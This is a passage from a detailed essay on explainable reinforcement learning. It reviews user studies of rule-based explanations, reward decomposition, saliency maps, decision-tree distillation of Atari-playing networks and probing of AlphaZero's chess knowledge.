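X has one pair, 1-4-7. If O blocked on 4, X could play 5 and make two pairs, so the position satisfies the rule. But O can play 5 and win instead. The order of the rules again prevents the mistake, because X had a faster win available whichever of its three marks came last.

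An accurate description of how MIPlain plays therefore has to include the order of its rules. Someone who reads the second rule alone as a definition of a won position will misjudge some positions that the program handles correctly. This flaw should not have affected the trial scores, because the positions for winning in two turns had no immediate win.

The participants read a text version of these rules, not the rules themselves. Ai and colleagues translated the rules with manual adjustments, removed repeated conditions and applied them to particular positions. The text also includes reasons that the rules leave out. In the three-turn rule, O's reply is a move after which X has no pairs. The comment that players saw, reprinted in Ai and colleagues' later study of circuits, adds the purpose of the reply, which is that the opponent "prevents you from getting a triplet".

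The benefit for wins in two turns came from annotated examples that people had prepared from a learned rule. Their preparation probably made the explanations better, but the trial can't show how much of the benefit was due to the rule and how much to the wording, the pictures or the contrast with a wrong move.

### Later trials

The longest rule had done harm, which suggested that teaching in smaller steps might work better. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, using sorting instead of a game. Participants used a balance scale to put fruits in order of weight. They also learned to merge two ordered rows, the main step of an efficient method called merge sort. Half of the participants learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Within each half, one group received explanations of merging based on learned rules.

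The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Those who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task. Ai and colleagues had used the cognitive window to predict this for merging, because the learned rules took no less work to apply than the simplest solution. This time they made the prediction in advance, but it was again a prediction of no effect.

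The benefit of learning merging first may have another cause. All the groups took the sorting test last, so those who learned sorting first had a lesson and a test on merging between their sorting lesson and the sorting test, and may have forgotten more. The researchers acknowledge that they could not completely rule out such effects.

The researchers also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with the steps of known sorting methods. Among people who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, another efficient method, rose from 7 to 13 out of 20. This is encouraging, but people without explanations also changed their methods. In one of those groups, the number using something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9 out of 20.

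In the 2025 trial on finding faults in circuits, Ai and colleagues compared 40 people who learned from examples, 62 who also received explanations written by language models, and 42 who received short explanations written by experts. Participants had to choose the most informative test of a circuit, then solve equivalent problems about blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. Their score depended on how evenly the chosen test divided the possible faults, measured by entropy as in ID3.

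The explanations had no significant overall effect on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on the first test question. Among them, those given expert explanations did better on circuits than those given only examples, by about one standard deviation, while the language models' explanations made no difference. The first test question seems to have come after the teaching. If so, people's answers to it reflected what they had just learned as well as their prior ability.

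The same study had language models grade explanations of the Island Game. They graded new texts by language models higher than the original comments, which they rated as less accessible and less educational. The original comments were associated with better play for wins in two turns. Nobody tested the new texts on players, so they might be even better, but the results for circuits are a reason not to rely on the grades. The researchers think the language models' explanations were too long for the task and that the graders did not penalize their length.

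### No group saw the numbers

The biggest gap in these trials is the choice of comparison. In the Island Game, the control group saw example moves marked right or wrong, without explanation. No group saw bead counts or Q-values. The trial therefore can't show whether people learn more from readable rules than from numerical parameters, even though MIPlain comes from research that presents readability as an advantage over Q-learning and neural networks.

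Such a test would have been easy to add. A third group could have seen a Q-value next to each move during training and then taken the second test without the Q-values. These players could have seen which moves were best and how much worse the others were, which is more than the control group learned. The earlier sections give reasons to expect that players would carry little of this over to new positions, but this remains a guess until someone tests it.

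Two other groups are also missing. One would study MIGO's rules, which would test whether people find counting pairs easier than searching. The other would get a sentence of ordinary advice from a good player, such as "make two threats at once". If this advice helped players as much as MIPlain's explanations, a person could have given them the same benefit without the machine's learning. The 2025 trial included explanations written by experts, but the experts based them on the learned programs, so the trial doesn't provide this comparison.

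## Showing people the values behind a move

Other researchers have made a program's numbers easier to read before showing them to people. One way is to split each Q-value into named parts, such as damage dealt and damage taken. Another is to mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The trials below tested whether people understood the program, but none measured whether anyone played better afterwards.

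### Splitting a value into named parts

A Q-value combines everything the program expects to gain and lose into one number. But designers often build the reward from several kinds of event, and a program can keep these separate. In *reward decomposition*, it learns one Q-value for each kind of reward $c$ and adds them up to choose a move:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each part is trained much like an ordinary Q-value, but on only its own kind of reward. Researchers first used the method to speed up learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, used it to explain why a program chooses one move over another.

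Suppose a program in a strategy game can attack either a fort or a tank. It expects these rewards over the rest of the game:

| | Attack the fort | Attack the tank | Difference |
|:-|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Damage dealt | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| Damage taken | −45 | −20 | −25 |
| Enemies destroyed | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Allies harmed | −5 | −15 | +10 |
| Total | 40 | 15 | +25 |

An ordinary Q-learner would show only the totals, 40 and 15. The last column shows what the program gains and gives up by attacking the fort. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such a list to a *minimum sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the only disadvantage is 25 points of extra damage taken, and the extra damage dealt is worth 30, which is enough on its own to outweigh it.

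When the program learns to forecast the parts, it has to assume the same next move for all of them, and Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that many earlier algorithms did not. Suppose that on the next turn the program can charge, dealing 10 points of damage and taking 9, or retreat, dealing and taking none. The best total it can achieve is 1, by charging. But if it assumes whichever next move is best for each part alone, it forecasts 10 for "damage dealt" by assuming a charge and 0 for "damage taken" by assuming a retreat. The total is 10, which no move can achieve. The program would still choose by adding up these numbers, but a reader would expect it to deal damage without taking any.

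### Marking the screen

A *saliency map* marks the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. One common way to make one is to blur or change a small part of the picture and see how much the output moves:

$$S_i=\left|\,Q(s,a)-Q(s_i',a)\,\right|$$

Here $s_i'$ is the picture with part $i$ changed. Other methods trace the calculation backwards through the network.

Noughts and crosses shows what such a map can and can't tell a reader. Take the position with X on 1 and 3 and O on 2 and 9, where X wins by playing 7. Erasing one mark at a time changes the minimax value of that move as follows:

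| Mark erased | Value of playing 7 | Change |
|:-|:-:|:-:|
| none | 1 | |
| X on 1 | −1 | 2 |
| X on 3 | 0 | 1 |
| O on 2 | 1 | 0 |
| O on 9 | 1 | 0 |

The map would highlight both of X's marks and neither of O's, which is correct and fits the pair rule, since each X makes a pair with 7. But both marks are also in corners, so the map fits the bad advice "take the free corner" equally well. To find out which idea a program follows, someone has to test it on a position where the two lead to different moves, such as the earlier one with X on 2 and 4.

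Erasing one of X's marks also produces a position that can't occur in a real game, because X would have too few marks. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) raises the same objection to saliency maps for video games. The game would never display a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may reveal little about how it normally plays.

### What people understood

The newest comparison is discouraging for saliency maps. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people moments from the game with an explanation and asked which goal the program had been trained for. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

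| Explanation | Correct answers |
|:-|:-:|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Rewards expected at each of the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

For each of the four goals, the most common answer from people who saw a saliency map was wrong. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those were correct.

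The forecast of rewards also splits up a Q-value, but by time instead of by kind. With it, people identified goals more often than they would have by guessing, mostly because of one goal, losing a life. That was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus signs, and they identified it about half the time. They were right about 30% of the time on the other three goals.

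The test was somewhat unfair to the saliency map, which shows what affects a single move and isn't meant to reveal a long-term goal. Towers had also helped develop the other three explanations. Still, the people who misread the maps didn't realize it, which would be a problem in any use of them.

This trial didn't include bars with named parts, so the evidence for those comes from older work. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared such bars with saliency maps in a simple strategy game they had built. The program had to attack one of four objects on each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were harmed. Its Q-values had six parts, such as "enemy fort destroyed".

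The 124 participants had no background in computer science, though most had played strategy games. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the program would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the program made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

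People who saw both the maps and the bars gave better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues conclude that the combination was needed, since people who saw only one didn't do clearly better than those who saw neither. But when they pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence for maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The bars may well have helped on their own, but groups of about 30 were perhaps too small to show it.

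The bars also exposed a flaw that the program's play did not reveal. Even when it was attacking an enemy, the program often predicted large penalties for harming its allies, although it almost never attacked them. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and trace it to the learning method, SARSA. SARSA updates a value using the move the program actually makes next, even if that is a random move made to explore, whereas Q-learning uses the best next move. Some of these random moves hit allies during training, and the program still predicted the penalties after training, when the random moves had stopped. The eight participants who noticed the problem had all seen the bars.

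Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the program behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 participants who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps. But about half of all participants had seen them, so a 10 to 5 split could easily happen by chance.

Better descriptions didn't lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. At one decision, everyone who had only the reward bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they didn't realise how much weight the program gave to its own health. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant got one of these right by reasoning that the target had the lowest health of any enemy. People with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account, and one of them wrote that "it was confusing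 all around".

The timings also suggest overload. At every decision, people with both explanations took longer than the control group, by more than the sum of the delays that each explanation caused on its own. They hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A single decision could have up to 24 bars (six reward types for each of four targets) and 120 saliency maps (five for each bar).

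Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a clearer benefit from reward bars on a narrower task. They trained programs with different priorities to drive on a simulated highway or play Ms. Pac-Man. Participants had to say which of two rewards had higher priority in each program, for example speeding up or keeping to the right-hand lane. Some saw still images with reward bars, and others saw short videos of the program's behaviour. Those who saw the bars did better in both the highway study (127 participants) and the Ms. Pac-Man study (159 participants), but they were no more confident or satisfied than those who saw the best videos.

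Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this task suited the bars very well, because the questions were about the rewards labelled on the bars. Participants could often have answered by reading off the tallest bar. The researchers also seem to have trained each part separately, as in the example of charging and retreating. If so, the bars could have shown a program's priorities without being accurate forecasts.

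### Changing the game to check a map

Saliency maps have worked better when researchers used them for a modest claim and then tested it. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency on each object in several Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, two kinds of deep Q-network ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for two other learning methods.

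The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. Both kinds of deep Q-network lost almost all their score at some stages of training, while the programs with low saliency on the bricks played as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the displayed score affected none of the programs. In a version of Pong with two balls, programs mostly went for the ball with more saliency, even after the balls swapped colours.

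These tests support the claim that a program depends on an object, but they don't show what it uses the object for, and viewers misjudged this in ordinary Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that maps for Pong networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the networks seem to follow the ball, as a good player would. But a readable strategy trained on the same game chose its moves from the height of the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the networks played no better than random, although the ball was still visible.

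The networks had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle as a shortcut. The game's code makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the two are more than 99% correlated. The map had marked the opponent's paddle along with everything else that moved, so it was not exactly wrong. Viewers had assumed on their own that the ball was guiding the play.

A missing paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar, which alone could confuse a network. But Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but behaves differently, for example by standing still while the ball moves towards the program. They also tested simplified versions of many Atari games. People's scores rose in 13 of 15 games, while the networks' scores fell in most of them.

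*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) had earlier reported a quite different map for its own Pong program, with hardly any saliency on the ball as it approached. It suggested that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the program hardly needs to track them. The programs were different, so both maps could be accurate. But it is worrying that researchers could find a sensible interpretation both for a map that marked the ball and for one that didn't.

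Researchers rarely checked such interpretations. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims (7%) came with any further experimental evidence. This isn't the share that turned out to be true, because Atrey and colleagues didn't test the 46 claims. They tested three hypotheses of their own, using versions of two Atari games that let them move objects and change the score. None of the three held up:

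- *The program aims at tunnels.* In Breakout, a gap through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows, and the gap had high saliency. If the program had learned to recognise gaps, the saliency should have followed the gap when the researchers moved it sideways. Instead, it grew or faded depending on the position.
- *The program uses the displayed score as a guide.* In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Changing the score harmed play to different degrees, but saliency stayed much the same whether play suffered or not.
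- *The program watches for nearby enemies.* Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close. Measurements showed almost no relationship, and moving the enemies closer had no clear effect.

These results are weaker evidence against the maps than zero out of three suggests. The Breakout test measured saliency, not where the paddle went, so the program might still have aimed at some tunnels. In Amidar, the score evidently did affect play, so the map was right to mark it, though it didn't show how the program used the score. The tests also covered only one learning method. Still, they show that a person can watch these maps and form a convincing idea that fails when tested.

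Some saliency maps may depend little on what the network has learned. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes earlier tests on image classifiers in which certain methods produced maps with little connection to the learned weights. To guard against this, Beylier and colleagues repeat their main results with several methods and follow the same set of pictures throughout training.

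A direct check would require a complex system whose inner workings are fully known. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built one in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* by recreating the Atari console in a form that saliency methods can analyse. Their version reproduces all 64 supported games exactly, and anyone can trace a pixel back to the instruction that drew it. So far they have shown only that the approach is feasible. The check would test explanations of the console, not of a network playing on it, so a method that passed could still fail on a trained player.

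### Faithful numbers with borrowed names

Nobody needs a separate experiment to find out whether decomposed values affect a program's play, because the program adds them up and plays the move with the highest total. *Strategy Masking* (2025) makes use of this by multiplying each part by a number $m_c$ before adding:

$$Q_m(s,a)=\sum_c m_c\,Q_c(s,a)$$

If every $m_c$ is 1, the program plays as usual. Setting one to 0 removes that part, and making it negative turns a reward into a penalty. In the example above, removing "damage dealt" leaves −30 for attacking the fort and −25 for attacking the tank, so the program would switch to the tank. This is much like taking the corner beads out of MENACE's opening box.

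However, the bars accurately represent only the last step of the decision. They show that the program predicts 70 points of damage from attacking the fort, but not what in the position led to that prediction. Anderson and colleagues made saliency maps for individual bars to fill this gap, but these maps need testing, as all saliency maps do.

The argument also applies only to a program that chooses its moves by these values. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) rates footballers' actions by splitting the value of each action into parts for shots, for the end of a possession and for keeping the ball in the attacking third. The researchers set the weights of these parts by judgement. The footballers never compared these numbers, so the parts can explain a player's rating but not why the player passed.

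The labels are another weakness, because they usually come from the designer and nothing in the learning process checks them. If the code behind "allies harmed" also counted damage to empty buildings, the value shown by the bar would still count fully towards the choice of move, but the label would mislead readers. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to read the code for a reward, split it into parts and name them, so the designer may not have chosen the labels.

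A network can also split the reward into parts itself, but those parts have no names. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did this for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots sharks and has to surface for oxygen. The network split the reward into two parts, and the researchers used saliency maps to interpret them. One seemed to be about refilling oxygen and the other about shooting sharks. The researchers also let single parts choose the moves, and a part that they associated with surviving and rescuing divers tended to keep the submarine near the surface. This is better evidence for a name than a saliency map alone, because it shows what the part makes the program do.

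## Programs fitted to Atari-playing networks

The readable Pong strategy that relied on the opponent's paddle came from distillation. Delfosse and colleagues trained a neural network to play, then fitted a decision tree to its moves. Trees are difficult to train directly, so the network does the learning and the tree gives people something to read. Some of these trees play as well as networks. But a tree can match a network's score without explaining how the network plays, and it can be too large for anyone to follow.

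### How a tree learns from a network

The obvious method is to record the network's games and fit a tree to the positions and moves. But sooner or later the tree will make a mistake and reach a position that never came up in those games. It has no examples to go by there, so it will probably make another mistake. DAGGER (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm from 2011, deals with this by collecting examples from the tree's own games:

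1. Train a network until it plays well.
2. Record positions and moves from some of its games, and fit a tree to them.
3. Let the tree play, and record the positions it reaches.
4. Run the network on each of these positions to find the move it would have made, and add the results to the examples.
5. Fit a new tree to all the examples, and go back to step 3.

ID3 built its trees in similar rounds. Here, though, the labels come from a network instead of a player or a database of perfect play, so the tree also learns the network's mistakes.

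Kohler and colleagues compared the two methods on simple control tasks and simulated robots. Small programs played better when their training included positions from their own games.

DAGGER treats every position as equally important. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on it with VIPER, which gives each position a weight according to how much a mistake there could cost:

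$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected reward from position $s$ if the network chooses all the moves, and the second term is the expected reward after the worst possible move. VIPER then picks training examples at random, with probability proportional to their weights.

In noughts and crosses, for example, when X is on 1 and 3 and O is on 2 and 9, X's best move has a minimax value of 1 and the worst has a value of −1, so the weight is 2. On the empty board every move has a value of 0, so the weight is 0 and any opening move will do. A small tree can therefore use its few branches on positions where the choice of move matters. The weight is only a rough guide, because it compares the best move only with the worst. A position with one terrible move and eight good ones can have the same weight as a position with eight terrible moves and one good one.

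Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, another method from 2018, fits a short program instead of a tree. Researchers first define a small programming language and train a network. The method then searches for a program in that language that plays like the network, improving a candidate program in small steps. In a car-racing simulator, some of the programs drove more smoothly than networks and performed better on tracks not used in training. The language limits what the programs can express, so the language's designers influence the result, much as Shapiro's experts did by choosing the attributes.

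### Trees that win at Pong

Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to imitate a deep Q-network that won every point in Pong. The network played from the screen image, but the tree received a short list of numbers describing the ball's position and velocity and the position and motion of its own paddle. VIPER fitted 80 trees in turn, collecting ten games before each one, and kept the best. This table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 means winning every point:

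| Score | VIPER | DAGGER |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Weighting the positions made the tree that played perfectly about ten times smaller, but raising the score from 20 to 21 still took six times as many nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than they need to be to play as well as they do.

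A tree with 769 nodes is more than four times the size of Quinlan's chess tree, which a chess master couldn't understand. But Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted a strategy that a computer could check, and trees are much easier to check than networks.

A test on Pong itself measured how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different move. This took less than three seconds for each of five positions. A tool for checking networks, run on a separate network that took the same inputs as the tree, needed between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The test shows that small errors in the inputs won't change the tree's move, but not that the move is good.

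Bastani and colleagues could prove more about a simplified version of Pong because they knew its exact rules. In this version, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played the full 250 steps without losing in each of 50 test games.

To prove that the tree never loses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from each new position. The researchers used a program to search for exceptions to this condition, and it found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

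Either of two changes fixed this. One added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer move in the positions where the tree had gone wrong. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, the computer proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed is above a minimum.

### What a tree can say about its network

The original network did not have the flaw at the edge of the screen, so anyone who studied the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly attributed the tree's flaw to the network. The proof doesn't apply to the network either, and Bastani and colleagues point out that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other flaws.

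If the tree replaces the network, how closely it matches the network doesn't matter, because the proof applies to the program that is playing. If the network keeps playing, the tree explains its play only where the two agree, and may not explain it even then.

In Pong, VIPER's tree and the network it was fitted to may have made similar moves for different reasons. The tree could not have used the opponent's paddle, because the paddle was not among its inputs. The network saw the whole screen, so it could have learned to follow that paddle, as did the Pong networks that Delfosse and colleagues tested later. Nobody seems to have checked, but in ordinary games a network that followed the paddle would still have made similar moves to a tree that followed the ball.

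The usual measure of agreement, the percentage of positions in which both programs choose the same move, can also miss the one difference that decides the game. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which a player starts in the middle of a long corridor. The network walks left and goes through a door just before the end, where it gets the largest reward in the game. A slightly smaller reward is at the far right.

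| Program | Moves that match the network's | Reward |
|:-|:-:|:-:|
| Always walks left | 99 of 100 | none |
| Always walks right | 1 of 100 | almost the maximum |

The first program walks past the door. It would look like an excellent imitation to anyone who checked only the percentage.

Real results can be nearly as misleading. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* and *ReShap*, its successor, fit trees and formulas to networks. One of the formulas, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each move and picks the move with the highest total. Besides Atari games, *ReShap* covers Lunar Lander, in which the player has to land a spacecraft gently:

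| Source and game | Readable program | Agreement | Reward compared with the network |
|:-|:-|:-:|:-:|
| SILVER, Ms. Pac-Man | logistic regression | 82.9% | noticeably lower |
| SILVER, Road Runner | tree | 54.7% | slightly higher |
| *ReShap*, Lunar Lander | tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| *ReShap*, Lunar Lander | logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The last program earned almost twice as much reward as the network it was imitating. It plays better than the network, so it can hardly be a good description of how the network plays. *ReShap* concludes that reward should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That is sensible for choosing a program to use, but it would be a mistake for explaining a network, because reward doesn't show whether the program and the network play alike.

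*ReShap* fits its trees only to positions from the network's games, so the trees are never trained to recover from their own mistakes. This may be why the Lunar Lander tree did so badly despite agreeing with the network in 78% of positions.

Perfect agreement between a fitted program and a network can be worthless. One network in *ReShap* made the same move in all 173,506 recorded positions of Ms. Pac-Man. The tree fitted to it contained only that move and no tests, so it matched the network every time.

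### How a readable program exposed the Pong shortcut

The readable players that Delfosse and colleagues built start with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, which the researchers took from the console's memory. Supplied functions then calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to play from these numbers, and VIPER turns it into a decision tree. In Skiing, for example, one branch steers right if the signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

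Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the Pong tree relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable signal.

The researchers had not distilled this tree from the networks that played from images, so it does not explain those networks. Reading the tree made the researchers suspicious, which the saliency maps had not done, and gave them the idea of making the opponent invisible. The evidence about the image-based networks comes entirely from that test, not from the tree.

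Delfosse and colleagues corrected the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the player. The retrained player could play both ordinary Pong and Pong with an invisible opponent. It won by hitting steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching. Erasing the opponent's paddle from the training images might have fixed an image-based network too, but the researchers would first have had to know that the paddle was the problem.

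They also found a problem in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so programs learned to stay there and fight. The researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the revised program completed the level every time. The tree was less important for finding this problem, since anyone watching the game could have seen that the kangaroo wasn't climbing.

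The readable players scored at least as well as image-based networks in all nine games tested, and better in five. The comparison was unequal, however, because the researchers had removed concepts they considered irrelevant from the readable players' inputs and, in some games, added rewards. In Skiing, the extra rewards raised the readable player to human level, while both the image-based network and a readable player without this help did worse than random play.

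The trees also depended heavily on the supplied relations. Without them, the trees' scores fell in six of the nine games, while small networks did noticeably worse in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but each test in these trees uses a single number. For example, checking whether the ball is above the paddle takes one test if the tree is given the difference in height. If it is given only the two heights, it has to test whether the ball is above 10 and the paddle below 10, then whether the ball is above 20 and the paddle below 20, and so on up the screen. Leaving out one useful concept can therefore make a tree much larger without adding any new idea.

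### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with human readers are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could stand in for simulatability. They chose two, corresponding to Lipton's two versions of the idea:

- The time a computer takes to choose one move stands for the effort of working through a single decision.
- The size of the program in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it.

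These measurements are unfair if one program uses a fast library and another doesn't. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote each program as a plain sequence of arithmetic and "if" statements in Python. Before this step, programs of the same type got almost the same result whatever their size.

They compared 15 types of program: linear formulas, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of decision tree whose tests can combine several inputs, and four sizes of small neural network. Fitting these to existing expert networks produced about 40,000 programs. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots, and only 400 for four Atari games.

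Trees were faster than networks, but networks could take up less space, so which is easier to read depends on whether readability is measured by speed or size. This fits Lipton's warning that trees are not inherently readable.

Whether readability reduced performance depended on the task. In Lunar Lander, programs could become simpler up to a point without scoring lower, and a small network offered the best compromise. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and only programs above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a program generalise. In Seaquest, none of the fitted programs, including the small networks, reached the target score, so the failure isn't specific to trees. Programs received 180 numbers per position in Seaquest and 20 in Pong, and the number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good program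 could be.

Kohler and colleagues tested their measures against earlier findings about what people can read easily, such as that trees are generally easier than formulas. The measures fit reasonably well, but they would probably have failed on Shapiro's rook endgame, where the unreadable trees were smaller on average and took less computation to run than the readable set. The measures also don't reflect whether the inputs mean anything to a reader. Replacing "height of the ball" with "feature 12" would make a program slightly shorter and no slower.

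### Rules that choose between networks

An Atari player chooses a joystick movement many times a second, and a readable strategy has to account for all of these choices. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* that rules for individual movements often become so numerous that the strategy is unreadable, and they print examples. As with the chess endgame trees, a person could follow each test in these strategies but not take in the whole.

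NEXUS uses rules only to choose between skills. In Seaquest, one skill is shooting enemies and another is surfacing for oxygen. Each skill is a neural network with its own reward, and it chooses the joystick movements while active. A language model can use the game's manual to help write the rules and rewards.

In the fully symbolic version, the rules' conditions never overlap, so exactly one rule accounts for each choice of skill. A second version allows several conditions to hold at once and uses learned Q-values to choose between the skills they permit. If the submarine is low on oxygen and an enemy is close, for example, the rules show that both surfacing and shooting are allowed, but the choice between them depends on two Q-values produced by a network.

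Emunds and colleagues report that ordinary networks trained on Seaquest mostly learned to shoot, while NEXUS learned the game's skills more evenly. They also found that NEXUS was less likely to collect points in ways that defeat the purpose of the game.

The rules are short because they leave out a lot, including the joystick movements, so they aren't a strategy on their own. A reader can see that the submarine is surfacing because its oxygen is low, but not which way it will steer around a shark or why. The name of a skill describes what its reward was meant to encourage. A network trained to "shoot enemies" could rely on a shortcut, as the Pong networks did, and the rules would look the same.

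The fully symbolic version has another limit on what people can learn from it. Its rules are fixed before training, so everything the program learned by playing is in the networks.

### Asking people to follow a tree

The two studies that tested readers were small, and both used Ms. Pac-Man. SILVER recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* had 50 participants. Each participant saw a decision tree and four positions, and had to work out which move the tree would make in each. The researchers recorded the answers and the time taken, and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

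The tree did not mention ghosts, pellets or walls. A neural network had first compressed the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree tested those. In one branch of SILVER's tree, the steps are:

- Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283.
- Feature 4 is at most 2,304.729.
- Feature 2 is at most 6,694.608.
- Therefore make move 7.

One of the questions in *ReShap* gives feature 12 as 6,892.513, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 2 as 6,187.522. All three conditions hold, so the answer is move 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can get this right without having seen Ms. Pac-Man. The task tests simulatability, but a perfect score would not show that people understood why the move made sense, or even what was happening in the game. The network that produces the 16 numbers, and so determines which branch the tree takes, also remains unexplained.

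Translating the decision tree into English doesn't make it easier to understand. *ReShap* used a language model to do this, and the output explained one decision as "feature F13 exceeded its root threshold".

The four questions in *ReShap* fit the older tree from the SILVER study, not the paper's own new tree, which it says they concern. The new tree first tests feature 13 and then, in the printed example, features 7 and 11. The questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so nobody could answer them with that tree. The answers therefore seem to show how well people could follow the older tree, which the researchers had fitted to just 36 positions, one for each pair of Ms. Pac-Man's nine moves.

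The new trees also raise a question of faithfulness. *ReShap* prints only their first three levels, to keep them legible, but measures the agreement and reward of the full trees. The printed trees are therefore simplified versions of programs that themselves imitate a network.

Neither study had a group that worked without the tree or with a different kind of explanation, so no comparison supports SILVER's claim that its method substantially improves human understanding. The studies also did not have anyone play Ms. Pac-Man before and after reading the tree, so they provide no evidence on Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

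The participants saw only Ms. Pac-Man. Lunar Lander would have been a better game for testing readers because its inputs are physical quantities. For example, one branch of *ReShap*'s tree fires the main engine if the spacecraft is falling faster than 0.1 and its rate of rotation is at most 0.02. A reader could judge whether that is a sensible way to land, and perhaps try it.

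## Teaching grandmasters what a chess network knows

Four chess grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, tried to solve chess positions, studied material from a neural network, and then tried to solve new positions. Readers of the Ms. Pac-Man trees were never tested this way. The neural network belonged to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and nobody had turned it into a tree or a set of rules. If the grandmasters learned from it, people can learn from knowledge stored in parameters without a readable strategy in between.

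### Looking for ideas that players already have

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Before AlphaZero moves, a search program runs the network on many possible continuations. Inside the network, the position passes through 20 blocks of calculation, each producing 16,384 numbers called *activations*. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations differ from position to position.

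McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar chess ideas in these activations. They counted as a concept anything that a programmer can compute from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept and each block they fitted a *probe*, which tries to predict the concept from a weighted sum of the activations $z$:

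$$g(z)=w_1z_1+w_2z_2+\dots+w_nz_n+b$$

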